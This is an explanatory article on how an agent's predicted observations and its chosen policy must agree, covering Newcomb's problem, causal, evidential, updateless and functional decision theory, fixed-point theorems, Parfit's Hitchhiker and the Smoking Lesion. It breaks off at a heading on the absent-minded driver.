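# Self-consistency between an agent's predicted observations and its chosen policy

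## How a policy shapes what the agent observes

An agent's predicted observations and its chosen policy are self-consistent when the agent expects to observe what its policy will in fact bring about, and would choose that policy given that expectation. This requirement is trivial for most everyday choices. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can forecast the weather first and choose afterwards, because the choice doesn't affect the weather. But when the forecast covers things that depend on the choice, the agent needs the policy to work out the forecast and the forecast to choose the policy. Philosophers, economists, game theorists and machine learning researchers have all encountered this circularity, mostly under different names.

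Before each *action*, an agent receives an *observation*, which is whatever it takes in from its *environment*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible observation. When a single observation reveals only part of the situation, the rule has to use the whole record of actions and observations so far. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a policy must therefore treat two situations alike whenever their records are the same, even if the situations themselves differ. A policy also covers observations that never arrive. For example, a person's settled answer to a question is part of her policy even if nobody ever asks it.

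### Two routes from policy to observation

A policy affects what an agent observes most familiarly through the agent's earlier actions. A chess player who opens differently will face different positions ten moves later. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe this with a dualistic model, in which the agent is separate from the environment and influences it only by acting, and the environment has no other information about the agent. This model is accurate enough for a program playing chess or Go.

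An agent's forecast depends on its policy because its later actions help cause its later observations. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plans what to do if it receives a certain observation, receives it, and then does something else. They call this time inconsistency and attribute it to bad planning. The agent mispredicted its own future actions, so its forecasts beyond that point assumed a policy it would not follow. Agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, with a horizon that moves forward at each step, are prone to this, while agents that plan for a fixed finite lifetime are not.

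A change of policy can also change the observations before the agent has done anything. This can happen when some part of the environment, called a *predictor*, forecasts what the agent does or would do and responds to that forecast. Everitt and colleagues mention employers who judge whether their employees are trustworthy and parents who guess at their children's intentions, and they add that a predictor of an AI system might have its source code. For these cases they replace the dualistic model with one in which the agent is part of the environment, and the environment has a hidden state containing information about the agent that the agent lacks.

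An experiment can correctly measure the effect of an agent's actions and still give a false forecast for a policy of taking those actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes an imagined experiment in which a driverless car picks at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they behave the same way around it on both kinds of day. Careful driving presumably does better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if a company then deploys the careful car widely, other drivers learn that it rarely takes risks and start cutting in front of it. Journeys become much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety gain disappears.

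Bell and colleagues formalize this. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the action. In their version, the Newcomblike decision process, both may also depend on the agent's policy, including the probabilities it gives to actions the agent does not take. Such an environment is *policy-dependent*.

### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

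The name comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and the agent may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. If it forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside; if it forecast that the agent would take both, it left the box empty. The agent knows all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs:

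| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Yet people who take one box mostly walk away with a million, and people who take both mostly do not. What the agent finds in the opaque box follows from its policy, although nothing it does at the table moves any money. (With two transparent boxes the contents would become an input to the choice, which brings difficulties of its own.)

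An agent following *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the action with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. The prediction has already been made, so the agent assigns the same probability to the box being full whichever action it considers, and it therefore takes both boxes.

An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) treats each action as evidence about the hidden state and chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. If the predictor is right with probability r whatever the agent chooses, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × r on average and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000, so the agent takes one box whenever r is above 0.5005.

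Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior and follows it whatever it observes. Wei Dai first described the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) compactly states the later form, in which the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before receiving any input, then applies the best one. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, the agent takes one box under the best mapping.

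Philosophers disagree about which answer is right. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31.4 per cent favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured one. Defenders of one-boxing argue that one-boxers end up with more money. Causal theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, but still hold that the act is irrational. EDT also has counterintuitive implications. Suppose a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and someone hands you a kitten. You would enjoy petting it, but doing so is evidence that you are infected, so under EDT you should not pet it, even though petting does not cause infection. The parasite affects your behaviour but does not predict it, and abstaining does not cure you.

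UDT differs from both CDT and EDT in one of Dai's own cases. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor makes no mistakes. If the agent's policy is to pay, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. A UDT agent pays. CDT and EDT agents refuse once they have seen heads, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand to pay, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out. The payment on tails depends on the agent's policy for heads, even though the agent does not observe heads in that case.

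Bell and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem that shows how the value of an action differs from the value of a policy. The agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. In their units, taking one box pays 10 if the predictor has filled it and 0 if not, while taking both pays 15 or 5. For any fixed p, taking both is worth 5 more. But the policy's value is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p. This increases with p, so the best policy is to always take one box.

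### The condition in two halves

Let b be the agent's forecast, a probability distribution over the observations it may receive. Let e(π) be the distribution that policy π actually brings about, by either route. And let C(b) be the set of policies that the agent would choose given forecast b. The forecast and the policy are consistent when

b = e(π)  and  π is in C(b).

The equation on the left makes the forecast accurate, and the requirement on the right makes the policy one that the agent would choose. Either can hold without the other. The driverless car's designers might choose sensibly given their experiment but be wrong about what follows. They might also forecast perfectly what a timid car would meet on the road and decide not to build one because of that forecast.

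The self-consistency condition doesn't specify how the agent chooses. That depends on C, which different decision theories define differently. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent takes both boxes whatever it expects to find, so its only consistent forecast is that the opaque box is probably empty. An EDT agent takes one box whatever it expects, so its consistent forecast is that the opaque box is probably full. Both forecasts are right and neither agent wants to change its choice, so the condition doesn't distinguish between them. A UDT agent satisfies the condition almost by construction, provided that it has e right, because it compares policies together with their consequences and so already has a forecast for the policy it picks.

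Economists have published similar conditions. *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (Kőszegi, 2009) models people who care about what they expect as well as what they get. In a personal equilibrium, a person's beliefs and behaviour are determined together, and what she does given her earlier beliefs must agree with those beliefs. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) defines a steady state for an agent learning how its world works, in which the agent's action is optimal given its beliefs and the observation that follows leaves those beliefs unchanged. The agent can reach this state without a correct picture of the world. Every model it still takes seriously must predict what it sees after the action it takes, but those models may all be wrong about an action it never tries.

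### What the fixed-point theorems guarantee

Together, the two halves require that π be in C(e(π)). This means that if the agent expects what π would bring about, π must be among the policies it would choose. A *fixed point* of a function is a value that the function maps to itself or, if the function returns sets, a value that belongs to the set it is mapped to. A consistent policy is therefore a fixed point, and mathematicians know a good deal about when fixed points exist.

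By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous function from a non-empty compact convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. In ordinary space, "compact" means that the set is bounded and includes its edges, and "convex" means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In one dimension, the graph of a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal, where the output equals the input. If any requirement is dropped, a fixed point may not exist. Adding 1 to every number on an endless line moves every point. A quarter-turn of a circle also moves every point, because the center, which would be the fixed point, is not part of the circle.

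An agent that is indifferent between two policies could choose either, so C(b) can have several members and Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly. Kakutani's 1941 theorem covers functions that return a set for each point. It guarantees that some point belongs to its own set, as long as every set is non-empty and convex and the function has a *closed graph*. This is the set-valued counterpart of continuity, and it means that if a sequence of inputs and a matching sequence of outputs from their sets both converge, the limiting output belongs to the limiting input's set.

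Policies fit these requirements if the agent can randomise. With finitely many observations and actions, a policy is a list of probabilities, and these lists form a compact convex set. The deterministic policies alone are isolated points, so they do not form a convex set. If the agent takes the forecast as given and maximises expected utility, a mixture of two best policies is also best, so each C(b) is convex. If e is also continuous, and small changes in the forecast make only small changes in each policy's expected utility, a consistent pair must exist. Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem in this way to show that every continuous policy-dependent environment of the kind they study has a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action taken under it is still best assuming the agent follows that policy.

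How useful this is depends on whether continuity is realistic. Bell and colleagues think it often is. Even a predictor with the agent's source code may be unable to extract exact probabilities and have to estimate them by running the code many times, and these estimates shift gradually as the policy shifts. A predictor that reacts sharply to the difference between "never" and "almost never" violates the continuity assumption, so such a policy may not exist.

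Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems also guarantee less than is available in an ordinary Markov decision process. They establish that at least one fixed point exists, but not how many there are or how an agent might reach one. In a Markov decision process, the equation for the best attainable values also refers to itself, but it is a contraction, meaning that it pulls any two candidate solutions closer together, so it has exactly one solution. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* attributes the loss of this guarantee with several agents to the fact that each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

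### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a woman gets 40 messages a day if she answers her mail promptly, because prompt answers invite more mail, and 10 if she answers slowly. She answers promptly when she expects fewer than 20 messages a day, answers slowly when she expects more, and is indifferent at exactly 20. The number of messages depends linearly on her overall habit, so if she answers promptly with probability p, she gets an average of 10 + 30p a day. For simplicity, her forecast is this average.

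Neither pure policy is consistent. If she always answers promptly, she should expect 40 messages, but then she would answer slowly. If she always answers slowly, she should expect 10, but then she would answer promptly. If she answers promptly with probability 1/3, she should expect 10 + 30 × 1/3 = 20 messages. At 20 she has no preference between answering promptly and answering slowly, so this mixture is consistent.

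A consistent forecast exists here because she can randomise and is indifferent at 20. If she also answered slowly at exactly 20, the graph of C would no longer be closed and no policy would pass. Even when a solution exists, she may not find it. If each morning she expects yesterday's number, she will alternate between 40 and 10 indefinitely. *Unintended Consequences* describes a similar problem. In a deterministic environment, its learning agent always reaches a steady state, but uncertainty about the circumstances can make the best action cycle forever.

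The consistent forecast is unique in this example because more mail makes her less prompt. If a full inbox spurred her on and an empty one made her lazy, there would be three consistent forecasts: always prompt with 40 messages, always slow with 10, and the one-third mixture with 20. Whichever of these she expected would come true. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* makes the same point about self-confidence, where believing that one can improve encourages the effort that makes it true, and doubting it discourages that effort.

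A consistent policy need not be good for the agent. The woman with the reversed temperament may loathe a crowded inbox, yet her policy is consistent and leaves her with 40 messages a day. The best policy may also be inconsistent. Suppose that the original woman would, all things considered, prefer having 10 messages and answering them slowly to any other arrangement. Her best policy is then to answer slowly every day, but as soon as she expects only 10 messages, she will want to answer them promptly.

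## Observations that the agent's own policy rules out

In the original version of Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses before learning whether the large box contains $1,000,000. If both boxes are transparent, it sees the contents first, so its policy must specify what to do if the large box is full and what to do if it is empty. Suppose the predictor is perfect, the small box always holds $1,000, and the large box holds $1,000,000 if and only if the agent in fact takes that box alone. The contents the agent can see then depend on its policy.

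An agent that takes one box whatever it sees can find the large box full, because it will then take only that box, as the rule requires. It can't find the box empty, because it would still take only that box, and the rule would then require the box to be full. By the same reasoning, an agent that always takes both boxes can only find the large box empty. If an agent takes one box when the large box is full and both when it is empty, the rule holds either way and doesn't settle what the agent sees. An agent that does the opposite breaks the rule whatever the predictor puts in the box.

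| Action if the box is full | Action if the box is empty | What the agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| takes one | takes one | only a full box |
| takes both | takes both | only an empty box |
| takes one | takes both | either |
| takes both | takes one | neither |

Each policy maps the contents of the box to an action, and the rule maps that action back to contents. The possible observations are the fixed points, meaning the contents that these two steps leave unchanged. Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists, because "full" and "empty" are isolated points.

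A predictor that randomises can be consistent where no definite prediction is. Suppose it fills the large box with probability q, which must equal the overall probability that the agent takes one box. The agent in the bottom row takes one box only when the large box is empty, which happens with probability 1 − q. So q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/2. The predictor then has the right probability but the wrong contents every time, because the agent takes both boxes when it sees that the large box is full and one box when it sees that it is empty.

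### What the predictor asks

*Good and Real*, by the computer scientist Gary Drescher, discusses transparent boxes under a different rule. His predictor fills the box if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing the million. It can check this by simulating the agent in front of a full box, or by running the agent's program with "full box" as the input. Each policy determines what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so each policy leads to exactly one observation.

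An agent might take one box when the large box is full and both when it is empty. Under Drescher's rule, the predictor makes a mistake if it leaves the large box empty for this agent, because the agent would have taken one box if it had seen the million. The mistake looks like a correct prediction because the agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty.

A predictor could just as well ask what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, and fill the box if the answer is "take one". This also gives one observation per policy, but the payoffs change:

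| Policy (if full / if empty) | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| one / one | sees full, gets $1,000,000 | sees full, gets $1,000,000 |
| both / both | sees empty, gets $1,000 | sees empty, gets $1,000 |
| one / both | sees full, gets $1,000,000 | sees empty, gets $1,000 |
| both / one | sees empty, gets $0 | sees full, gets $1,001,000 |

Under Drescher's rule, any policy of taking one box when the large box is full earns the million, whatever the agent would do if it were empty. If the predictor instead asks what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, the best policy is to take one box when it is empty and both when it is full. The agent then earns the million because of what it would do in a situation it never meets, and takes the extra $1,000 as well. The best choice on seeing a full box therefore depends on which question the predictor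 asks.

CDT and EDT agents take both boxes under either rule. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange between Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an anonymous correspondent, explains why EDT agents take one box when the contents are hidden but both here. Once the agent can see the contents, taking one box gives it no new evidence about them. Soares defends *functional decision theory* (FDT), a close relative of UDT. Under FDT, an agent picks the output of its decision procedure that has the best effects across every instance of that procedure, including any copy that a predictor runs. An FDT agent facing Drescher's predictor takes one box.

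The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this is a mistake. He gives the causal decision theorists' argument for taking both boxes here too, but grants that almost everyone who takes one box, irrationally in his view, ends up richer.

Contributors to the forum thread *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem* disagree about the empty box. One holds that the agent should take one box even if it sees that the box is empty. The agent may suppose that the predictor has made a mistake or that its own senses are deceiving it, and an agent that can really do this will never have to. Another replies that people should change their behaviour in response to new evidence, and that taking one box contradicts the stipulation that the predictor is never wrong. If the contents must match what the agent in fact does, both have a point, because the contradiction prevents an empty box from appearing. But this leaves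 it unclear what it means to have a policy for an observation that one cannot have.

### The hitchhiker who never pays

Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a starker version of this problem. A man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying. Suppose that he loses 1,000,000 units of utility if he is left in the desert and 50 if he pays, and that the driver's predictions are always correct.

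A man who never pays will be left in the desert. Asking what he would do in town requires supposing that he is there, which contradicts the description of the driver. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement (the principle of explosion). For example, if P is true, then "P or the moon is made of cheese" is true. If P is also false, the moon must be made of cheese. So one can prove both that the man in town would refuse to pay and that he would pay.

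In *Conditional Consistency*, Chris Leong describes scenarios like this one, which are consistent only if the agent makes certain choices. Being in town is *conditionally consistent* because only a man who pays can be there. The wiki entry *Perfect Predictor* points out that this makes it unclear what the driver is predicting. She has to work out what the man would do in town before she decides whether to take him there, but if he is a man who never pays, that question assumes an impossible situation.

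In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong considers giving the driver a small chance of error. Suppose she draws a number from 1 to 10,000, picks up anyone if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Then a man who never pays could reach town. Even if she draws 120, we can easily imagine that she had drawn 1, so it makes sense again to ask what he would do in town.

Leong objects that an agent may reasonably act differently with a perfect predictor than with one that hardly ever errs. The utilities above support this if the driver raises her price to 999,950. If she predicts perfectly, a policy of paying loses 999,950 and a policy of refusing loses 1,000,000, so paying is better. If she mistakenly picks up one refuser in 10,000, refusing loses an average of 999,900, so refusing is better. A lower error rate narrows the range of prices at which the better policy differs from the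 one for a perfect predictor, but the range disappears only when the error rate is zero.

The driver might instead predict whether it would be coherent to put the man in town. Leong rejects this too, because it is unclear what it means to commit to not paying in an impossible situation. Committing to make the situation impossible is no clearer, since anyone in a situation knows that it is possible. All impossible situations also look the same, because everything follows from a contradiction.

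### Impossible inputs

Leong's own fix is to ask what the man would do given an input that represents being in town. Leong's model has three possible sequences of observations: the man is in the desert at the start, he is in town later, or he is still in the desert later. A fixed procedure converts each sequence into a number, which labels a description of the world that leaves out how the man decides. The man's decision rule takes this number and returns an action.

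To make her prediction, the driver can now take the observations that a man who pays would have on reaching town, convert them into a number, and feed that number into the decision rule of the man in front of her. If he never pays, the result is "don't pay". She derives no contradiction, because she has only evaluated a function at one input and hasn't assumed that he is in town.

The man himself could treat such an input sensibly. His model implies that he can't be in town, but it might be wrong. A commitment to refuse in town then means that he will refuse if he ever receives those observations. A commenter on *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* makes a similar point about an agent that always takes both boxes. The predictor can show a simulation of the agent a simulated full box and see what it does, and the predictor and the agent can both be ordinary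 computer programs.

After publishing the idea, Leong noticed that UDT already contains something very similar. A UDT policy gives an output for every input, including observations that the agent could not receive without contradiction. The driver looks up the policy's output for "in town". UDT uses a function that assigns probabilities to the ways events might unfold, given each input and output, whereas Leong uses a procedure for turning observations into descriptions of the world. Leong thinks his version makes it clearer that predictors respond to what agents do with inputs and never need to place anyone in an impossible situation.

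Any real agent works on inputs, so it is simpler to start there than to reason about the impossible situation in a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. There are several such logics, and they may disagree about what the man would do, so someone would have to justify choosing one.

Economists face a similar problem. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* points out that the set of all acts must include incoherent ones, which assign a consequence to a state that rules it out. The paper discusses three ways of handling these acts and finds each unsatisfactory, because each limits what experiments on people's choices can reveal about their beliefs.

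Leong suggests applying his method to questions such as what would follow if the thousandth digit of pi were even. An agent can receive "the digit is even" as an input and respond without contradiction, but Leong admits that this does little to settle how the agent should respond.

### Reasoning from an impossible premise

Replacing situations with inputs helps a predictor reason about someone else, but it is harder for an agent to reason about its own actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) emphasises that an agent that is part of its environment has to reason about itself as one more physical thing. If the agent also knows its own program, it may be able to prove what it will do. The assumption that it does anything else then contradicts what it has proved, so it can prove anything from that assumption.

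The standard illustration is the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount and taking the $10 leads to a smaller amount. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This procedure looks safe because no such proof ought to exist.

Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. Its program then makes it take the $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in classical logic an if-then statement with a false premise is true. The agent can therefore prove, by examining its own program, that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this can also prove S. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore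 finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

The agent doesn't take the $10, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true in the logician's sense, but it is useless as a guide to what would have happened if the agent had taken the $10. This is called a *spurious counterfactual*. Leong credits a writer known as cousin_it with noticing, years earlier, that inconsistent situations with predictors cause the same problem. A hitchhiker who has proved that he will pay could go on to prove that refusing would kill him, or that it would make him rich.

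Asking what a program returns for an unusual input avoids the impossible observation, but the agent must still consider impossible actions, because a deterministic program returns only one output for each input and comparing options means considering outputs it won't return. Soares accepts this in the MIRI exchange. He argues that any deterministic procedure for working out what to do must imagine some impossibilities, so the dispute between decision theories is over which ones to imagine. Nobody yet has a general method for choosing them, although he thinks the right choice is known in many simple cases.

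### Which agents a problem can contain

Philosophers usually set out a decision problem by describing what the agent believes and what it can do. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, calls such a description a *decision point*. A decision point can be coherent even if a particular agent could never reach it. For example, an agent that always takes both boxes can coherently believe that it is looking at a full box. Drescher's predictor would never show it one, but the description doesn't include that fact.

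Demski therefore redefines a *decision problem* as a function from decision procedures to worlds, possibly with some randomness. A *decision procedure* is a function from decision points to actions, and a world is a record of what happened, including what the agent did. The resulting world can depend on the procedure's outputs at any number of decision points, but not on its source code.

Transparent boxes with Drescher's rule fit this definition. The predictor runs the agent's procedure on the decision point with a full box and puts in the million if the answer is "take one". The procedure is then run on whatever the boxes really contain, and the result is recorded. This works for any procedure. The rule that the contents must match what the agent actually does isn't a function of this kind, because it permits two worlds for one policy and none for another.

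It must also be possible to put the agent into the problem without misinforming it. Demski offers two ways to make this precise. One of them, *observation calibration*, requires the agent's beliefs on observing o to equal P(· | o) whenever P(o) is greater than zero, where P is the distribution over worlds that the problem produces for a given procedure. If P(o) is zero, any beliefs are allowed. An agent that always takes both boxes never sees a full one, so its beliefs on seeing a full box can't be miscalibrated, and Drescher's version satisfies observation calibration for every procedure.

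*Subjective-state calibration* is stricter about simulations. It requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate across all the times the problem runs the agent's procedure with those beliefs, whether or not the run is real. Drescher's version fails this condition for an agent that always takes both boxes, because the predictor runs the agent's procedure with the belief that the box is full while the real box is empty. For the version to pass, the predictor may give the simulated agent only the belief that the box appears to be full, and the agent must then allow that it may be in a simulation.

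Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. It allows for predictors that imagine the agent seeing something that never happens, and these predictors are the main reason for wanting a theory like UDT. Subjective-state calibration suits theories in which the agent updates on what it sees, since it ensures that the agent has the information to choose well afterwards. But Demski says he could come to think the two conditions are equally expressive, so the apparent generality of observation calibration isn't yet a decisive argument for UDT.

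### The Smoking Lesion

Demski's definition matters most for the *Smoking Lesion*, a standard argument against EDT with the same structure as the case of the parasite and the kitten. A genetic lesion makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. A CDT agent who enjoys smoking will smoke, while an EDT agent is usually said to abstain.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, replaces smoking with chewing gum in this story because readers know that smoking does cause cancer. A gene inclines people to chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, against which chewing gum offers some protection. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers die of an abscess. Among people without it, 8 per cent of chewers and 11 per cent of non-chewers do. Yudkowsky also gives overall death rates of 90 per cent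 for chewers and 10 per cent for non-chewers, but these can't come from the same population, because the overall rate for chewers would have to lie between 8 and 89 per cent.

A hypothetical population that does add up has 10,000 people, half of them with the gene. Nine in ten carriers chew gum, and one in ten of the others do:

| | Chew gum | Deaths | Don't chew gum | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
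| Gene | 4,500 | 4,005 | 500 | 495 |
| No gene | 500 | 40 | 4,500 | 495 |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,045 (80.9%) | 5,000 | 990 (19.8%) |

Chewers die about four times as often as non-chewers because 90 per cent of them carry the gene. Chewing itself lowers the risk, both for people with the gene and for people without it.

An agent known to follow CDT chews whether or not it has the gene, because chewing helps either way. Its choice therefore carries no information about its genes, and its chance of having the gene stays at 50 per cent. Its risk of death is the average of 89 and 8 per cent, or 48.5 per cent. If it somehow didn't chew, its risk would be the average of 99 and 11 per cent, or 55 per cent. The figure of 80.9 per cent, which was supposed to make the choice difficult, is false of this agent. If the whole population followed CDT, everyone would chew and the study would find no correlation.

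A CDT agent that knows its own decision theory can't believe both that the statistics in the Smoking Lesion are right and that they apply to it. Demski concludes that nobody can consistently put CDT into that problem. No mechanical method makes a CDT agent's choice depend on its genes, whereas Drescher's predictor in the transparent boxes problem has a mechanical way to handle any procedure.

EDT doesn't fit the story well either. An EDT agent that abstains regardless of its genes also has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the gene. If its beliefs are accurate, it gives chewing a probability of zero, so it can't work out what chewing would be evidence of. Demski suggests letting the agent's hand tremble, so that it occasionally takes an action it didn't choose. If the trembles are unrelated to the gene, the calibrated risks are again 48.5 per cent for chewing and 55 per cent for abstaining,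 so EDT also recommends chewing. The agent abstains only if it bases its beliefs on people who decide differently.

The *tickle defence* of EDT leads to the same conclusion by different reasoning. Suppose the gene affects people's choices by giving them an urge to chew, and the agent can notice the urge. Once it has, its choice gives it no further evidence about the gene. Yudkowsky says that the defence's proponents believe it leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it brings EDT close to CDT in general.

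The philosopher David Lewis grants that the tickle defence shows a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thinks a decision theory should also cover agents who are only partly rational. Someone who doesn't know her own motives still has to choose, and it makes sense to ask which choice would be rational for her.

Demski replies that this treats decision theory as a source of advice, while he is interested in how to design an agent. No designer would deliberately build in such a flaw, and even an agent that cannot inspect its own motives should learn from experience how it behaves. He concedes that calibration is often unrealistic, since agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances and Bayesian learning doesn't always correct them.

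Lewis is right about people, since a woman who reads the gum study without knowing what draws her to gum still needs an answer. CDT's answer, to chew, is a good one because chewing lowers her risk by ten points if she has the gene and by three if she doesn't. But we can't use the case to compare the theories' performance by assigning CDT agents a death rate of 80.9 per cent. Demski's rule is to compare two procedures only on problems that are calibrated for both.

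### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares goes further and counts it in a theory's favour if its followers can't end up in certain bad situations. In the MIRI exchange, he imagines an agent choosing between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, after which it will need a hospital visit costing $1,000. The agent also knows that it takes the $100 if and only if the ray has struck.

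An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean it had been hit, for a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1, which makes the claim about its behaviour true. A CDT agent takes the $100 because its choice has no effect on cosmic rays, which makes the claim false. An FDT agent does the same. Anyone can therefore control an EDT agent by telling it suitable facts about itself, but the same claims would be false if told to a CDT agent. Soares holds that the purpose of running a decision procedure is to make bad futures impossible, which CDT and FDT do here.

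His other example, *XOR blackmail*, involves an observation that the policy can rule out. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either she has no termites and would pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and would not pay.

If a homeowner's policy is to pay when she gets the letter, it arrives only when her house has no termites, and if her policy is to refuse, it arrives only when there are termites. Her policy affects whether she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 10 per cent, refusing costs her an average of $100,000 and paying $100,900. CDT and FDT agents refuse. EDT agents pay because, once they have the letter, they would be glad to learn that they were going to pay.

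Soares's correspondent is drawn to EDT's answer. Once the letter has arrived, paying seems to guarantee that there are no termites, since having them would be a contradiction. Soares replies that paying only wastes $1,000. To decide whether to send the letter, the predictor has to imagine her receiving it in a house without termites. If she would refuse to pay, that situation is inconsistent, and the predictor will never bring it about. As he puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". The predictor again asks what she would do with an input, even one she will never receive.

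### Leaving money in plain sight

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that this reasoning fails when an agent is certain of its situation and of every payoff. Under a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, such an agent should take the action that pays most. An agent that sees that the transparent box is full should therefore take both boxes and get $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000.

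MacAskill argues against FDT with an example in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note explaining that it predicted Right. FDT recommends taking Left. MacAskill finds it absurd to burn to death to save $100 when the bomb is in plain view.

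MacAskill's description leaves open what the simulated agent saw. If it saw a bomb in Left, the case works like Drescher's version of the transparent boxes. An agent whose policy is to take Left even when it sees a bomb there will almost always find no bomb and save $100, but once in 10²⁴ cases it will die. Before the agent sees the boxes, this is the better policy unless dying is worse than losing $10²⁶. With a perfect predictor it is better however bad dying is, because an agent with that policy never sees the bomb. But MacAskill's agent already sees the bomb, and taking Left would kill it however unlikely that situation was.

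MacAskill prefers to evaluate acts and dispositions separately, as causal theorists do in Newcomb's problem, and he extends this to Parfit's Hitchhiker. He argues that it is good to be someone who pays, because drivers rescue such people, but that this doesn't make it rational to pay after reaching town.

Soares answered a similar objection from his correspondent, who suggested that FDT is best in advance but that an agent should do whatever is best for it once it knows its situation. Soares says that he wants to be the kind of agent that sees two full boxes, and that he can act as if he had committed beforehand. He admits that no argument would persuade a true CDT agent, since CDT is internally consistent. He relies on people finding CDT's results unacceptable when they see what they would lose by following it.

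Commenting on MacAskill's critique, Demski objects to how the Bomb case begins. He argues that a decision problem should always come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's *construction*. The description of Bomb mentions a predictor and an error rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible, and he argues that these should count when comparing policies. By that standard, taking Left is optimal. MacAskill can reply that this changes the question, because he asked what to do after seeing the bomb.

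MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that if she had to do what was best by her prior, she would choose avocado, which is plainly wrong. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what she learns. By her prior, the best policy is to choose whichever she turns out to like, so she chooses hummus. Updating on the evidence leads to the same choice here, because nothing else depends on what she would have done had she preferred avocado. The two approaches lead to different choices in transparent Newcomb and Bomb, where a predictor responds to what the agent would have done had she observed something else.

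Demski acknowledges that UDT has the drawback of needing more inputs than CDT or EDT. Under CDT and EDT, an agent needs only its current beliefs and options, plus some causal information for CDT. A UDT agent also needs a prior from which to judge its policies, and the decision problem doesn't provide one. This is a small problem for an idealised Bayesian agent that starts out with a prior. For a person looking at a box with a million dollars in it, it is much less clear which prior to use, or which mathematical truths it should already include.

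## Beliefs about one's position that depend on one's policy

If an agent passes through several situations that look alike, its policy affects how often it finds itself in each, so its belief about where it is has to agree with its policy. This can happen without a predictor. According to LessWrong's page on the *absent minded driver dilemma*, bad memory alone links a forgetful driver's two decisions.

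### The absent-minded driver

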